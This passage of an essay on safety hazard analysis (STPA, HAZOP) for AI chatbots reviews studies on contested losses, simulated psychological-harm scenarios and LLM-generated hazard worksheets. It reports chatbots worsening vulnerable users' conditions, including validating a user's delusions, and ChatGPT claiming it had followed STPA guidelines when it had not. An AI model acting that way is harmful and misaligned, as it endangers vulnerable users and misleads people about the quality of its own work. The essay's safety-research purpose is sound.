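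STPA handles gradual harm better than the older methods because it defines hazards as states, so H2 did not need a triggering event. FRAM would probably add the most inside the operator's organisation, where people can observe the work. For example, a release team that overrules an uneasy tester and sees no harm may find it easier to do so again.

Carlucci and colleagues also write that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to let others audit the analysts' judgements rather than to eliminate judgement. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, likewise expects five experienced engineers to produce five different fault trees of one system. Both claims are based on experience rather than measurement.

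*STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly to make the results depend less on who does the analysis. This would make two teams' results more alike if they had chosen the same contexts, but not if only one of them had considered the user's sleep as a context.

### Disagreement about what counts as a loss

A plane crash is plainly a loss, but harms from AI are contested and depend on context, as Rismani and colleagues note. Siddique, for example, rates the severity of a robot arm moving unexpectedly as low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia, and he considers each rating correct.

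Changing the list of losses can change the result even when the facts stay the same. In the *Primer*'s table, a train stands at a platform with nobody in the doorway and no emergency, and the doors stay shut. The table classifies this as not hazardous, but a footnote adds that it would be hazardous if the analysis counted inconvenience to passengers as a loss.

Almost every chatbot row about attachment is like this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites research in which about 37% of users described their Replika chatbot as a partner. Some people would count each of these relationships as a loss, some would count only those that displaced a human one, and many of the users would be insulted by the question. Companies and legislators have found it easier to act where minors are involved. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, banned users under 18 in October 2025 after lawsuits over teenagers'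 suicides and other severe psychological harm.

Rismani and colleagues recommend drawing losses from published lists of harms, from regulation and from the people affected, and making the tensions between stakeholders explicit. That is the right procedure, but it cannot make stakeholders agree, and people who disagree about what counts as a loss will score the same analysis differently. Someone who sees no harm in a close bond with a chatbot will call U9 a false alarm, while a worried parent will call it a hit.

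Neither method can settle which outcomes should count as losses. An STPA team lists its losses at the start, so critics can object to them, whereas a HAZOP team may build the same judgement into the design intent without noticing. A company could also record which outcomes it decided not to count, and who made that decision.

### Sampling from real cases

If nobody can list every context, a tester can generate a large sample of them. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to severe harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done and what had happened to the user. It then wrote five variations of the case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, which gave 2,160 scenarios in total.

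The researchers turned each scenario into a conversation in which the user's condition worsens through recognised clinical stages. They ran these with four models, including GPT-5, for a total of 8,640 conversations and 157,054 turns. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely. Excluding the opening turns, 53% of replies were judged to improve the user's situation, 10% to make no difference and 37% to make it worse. The researchers sorted the harmful replies into 15 patterns.

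The researchers built every scenario around a known harm, so the 37% does not estimate how often chatbots harm people. The judge also saw each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could not tell a first lapse from a repeated one. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios and was one of the models tested, which might have favoured it.

For hazard analysis, the main question is whether the sample could include something unexpected. The 2,160 scenarios are variations on 18 cases, so a kind of harm missing from those cases is likely to be missing from the whole sample. If the scenarios were independent random draws from real use, they would have an 88% chance of including a situation that arises in one conversation in 1,000, and a 19% chance for one that arises in one in 10,000.

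A sample can also leave out part of the incident it started from, as one of the homicide cases shows. A 35-year-old man had become attached to a chatbot, and when the service changed he felt delusional grief and became aggressive towards his family and the police. The researchers based their variations on the chatbot's behaviour, which was to encourage him to see it as a person and never test his beliefs against reality. Neither of the two variations they describe, a teenager arguing about screen time and an adult afraid of the neighbours, involves a change to the service. Their template recorded only what the chatbot had done, so it had no place for the operator's change to the service, which is close to U11. An analyst who had drawn a control diagram beforehand would have had a reason to vary the operator's action too.

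Samples of real cases also reflect the bias of whoever reported them. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios* uses voluntary reports from pilots and other aviation workers, and warns that these favour hazards that people noticed and survived. The 18 chatbot cases probably favour, instead, deaths and crises that reached the news. Both kinds of sample would under-represent dependence that develops without an obvious incident.

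Testers can avoid some of this by sampling from clinical knowledge instead. Morrin describes a framework, SIM-VAIL, that combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from the chatbot, such as having a belief validated or avoiding a problem. This gives 30 scenarios, including some that no newspaper has reported. The framework scores every turn, but its conversations last at most ten turns, much shorter than the spirals in the chat logs.

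Sampling works best for measuring the rates in constraints that an analysis has already identified, and is a poor substitute for the analysis itself.

### Hazard analysis by language models

Language models can fill in thousands of rows that people would find tedious, which would answer one of the committee's objections to big STPA tables, but early attempts were bad. Slides from a June STPA workshop, *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), call ChatGPT's list of hazards for a satellite "still very wrong". The list gave failures of components, such as the onboard processor, instead of states of the whole satellite, and ChatGPT's output then stated that it had followed the STPA guidelines.

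Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a LLAMA model and a Gemini model the same plant drawing and asked each for a complete HAZOP worksheet. All four worksheets closely resembled one prepared by experts, with similarity scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid, meaning that they made sense as accounts of what could go wrong. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which about 13 would be valid at the highest validity rate. The safeguards were mostly procedures for staff to follow, with little variety.

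These models are now old, and later studies have tried to control the process better. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) let a language model propose a system's losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates four slots for each control action, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill every slot or explain why that slot does not apply. This requirement would have forced somebody to consider the fourth type, which is missing from Schulker's list.

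The number of unsafe control actions listed depended heavily on the model. Across three hardware systems (a car's emergency brakes, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o averaged 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. These counts do not show how many entries were correct or which model missed more.

Tetteh and colleagues then used their tool to analyse itself, which they call a meta-STPA. They had derived 29 rules for such a tool. Of these, 21 concern the analysis it writes, and eight concern its records and controls, such as logging every call to the model. Together, the analyses from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered 18 of the 21 and all eight. Those from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. The scoring used a keyword search, so it measured whether a topic came up, not whether the analysis was good. The result still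 suggests that better models identify more issues, and it makes the low figures from Lee and colleagues a poor guide to current models.

By November 2026, agents were doing much larger jobs. In Schweidtmann's *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), they turned a written task into a preliminary design for an ammonia plant, including simulations, drawings and a HAZOP, for $224 in model costs. When he planted faults in the design, the automatic checks found the ones their rules covered and missed the others. No independent engineer has reviewed the design, and he maintains that a HAZOP still needs a team. The workflows in Liang and Sin's *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (2026) can generate about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin rely on expert opinion to assess the rows because few real HAZOPs are available for comparison.

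The longer lists bring back the problem of false alarms. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes an automated form of STPA in which repeatedly asking a model for unsafe control actions found more of the real ones, but precision fell with each additional query. Having the model check each entry several times removed some of the false ones.

Generated scenarios also tend to be familiar. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) generated 8,356 risk scenarios for AI agents at work and had 45 workers rate 450 of them. The workers gave them 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality. Familiar, plausible scenarios suit a routine check, since most accidents have happened before in some form, but they are less useful for a new kind of product.

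The person who reviews the output may also do worse than if they had started from scratch. Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI draft spend their time checking what it contains, stop looking for what it omits, and doubt their own ideas when the draft does not mention them. His formulas for this effect are a theoretical model, and the 60% to 70% of time he assigns to checking is his own estimate. Even so, it is easy to follow his advice that engineers do their own analysis first and then ask the AI what they missed.

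Few engineers can now analyze these incidents without knowing the outcome, but a language model could, though none of these studies tried it. The model's training data would have to end before March 2025, because the newest models' training data covers the incidents. A researcher could give the model OpenAI's public documents from that time and ask for an STPA of ChatGPT, along with STPAs of several products that caused no scandal. If the model listed a user who is losing touch with reality as a context, without a prompt pointing that way, that would be better evidence than any reconstruction by someone who already knew the outcome. If it did not, that would prove little, because older models are weaker analysts.
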